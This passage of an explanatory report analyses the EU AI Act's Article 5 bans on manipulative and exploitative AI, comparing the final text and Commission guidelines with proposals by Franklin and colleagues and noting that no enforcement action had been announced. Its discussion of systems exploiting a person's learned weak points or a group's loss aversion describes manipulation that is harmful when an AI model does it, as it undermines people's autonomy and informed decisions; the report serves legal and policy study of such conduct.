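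The final Act solved the problem by dropping personality traits from the list. That made point (b) clearer but took away protection that Franklin and colleagues had wanted to extend. An AI system that exploits a middle-aged man's suggestibility could now fall only under point (a).

Franklin and colleagues' complaint about point (a) still applies to the text of the Act, which, as the Commission acknowledges, doesn't define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's guidelines explain some of these terms better than others. Franklin and colleagues had recommended a broad definition of subliminal techniques by Juan Pablo Bermúdez and others. Under that definition, people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and beliefs. The guidelines explain the term in almost the same way. They also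 describe an informed decision much as Franklin and colleagues did, as one made with an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's behaviour.

The Commission's explanation of "purposefully manipulative" is less satisfactory. Franklin and colleagues suggested looking for an incentive to change people, functional intent and covertness, though they admitted that guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert. The Commission refers instead to techniques that undermine "individual autonomy and free choices". Philosophers who disagree about manipulation will mostly agree that it undermines autonomy, but they will disagree about which influences do so. It is no easier to settle whether the cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level undermines anyone's autonomy than whether he manipulates them.

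Franklin and colleagues also wanted the Act to distinguish exploiting an individual from exploiting a group. A system has to learn a person's weak points to exploit them individually, which usually invades their privacy, but it can exploit a group by finding something that predicts how many people will react, such as the common tendency to avoid losses. The guidelines do not adopt this distinction. Under the Act, a system that played on most people's dislike of losses would fall under point (a), because those people do not share an age, a disability or an economic situation.

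So the guidelines answer much of the criticism, but they cannot settle it. The Commission says in its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), that they are not binding and that authoritative interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

Authorities have been able to enforce the prohibitions since 2 August 2025. But about a year after the prohibitions took effect, none had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. At that point, no regulator had publicly decided whether a real system fell under point (a), point (b) or neither.
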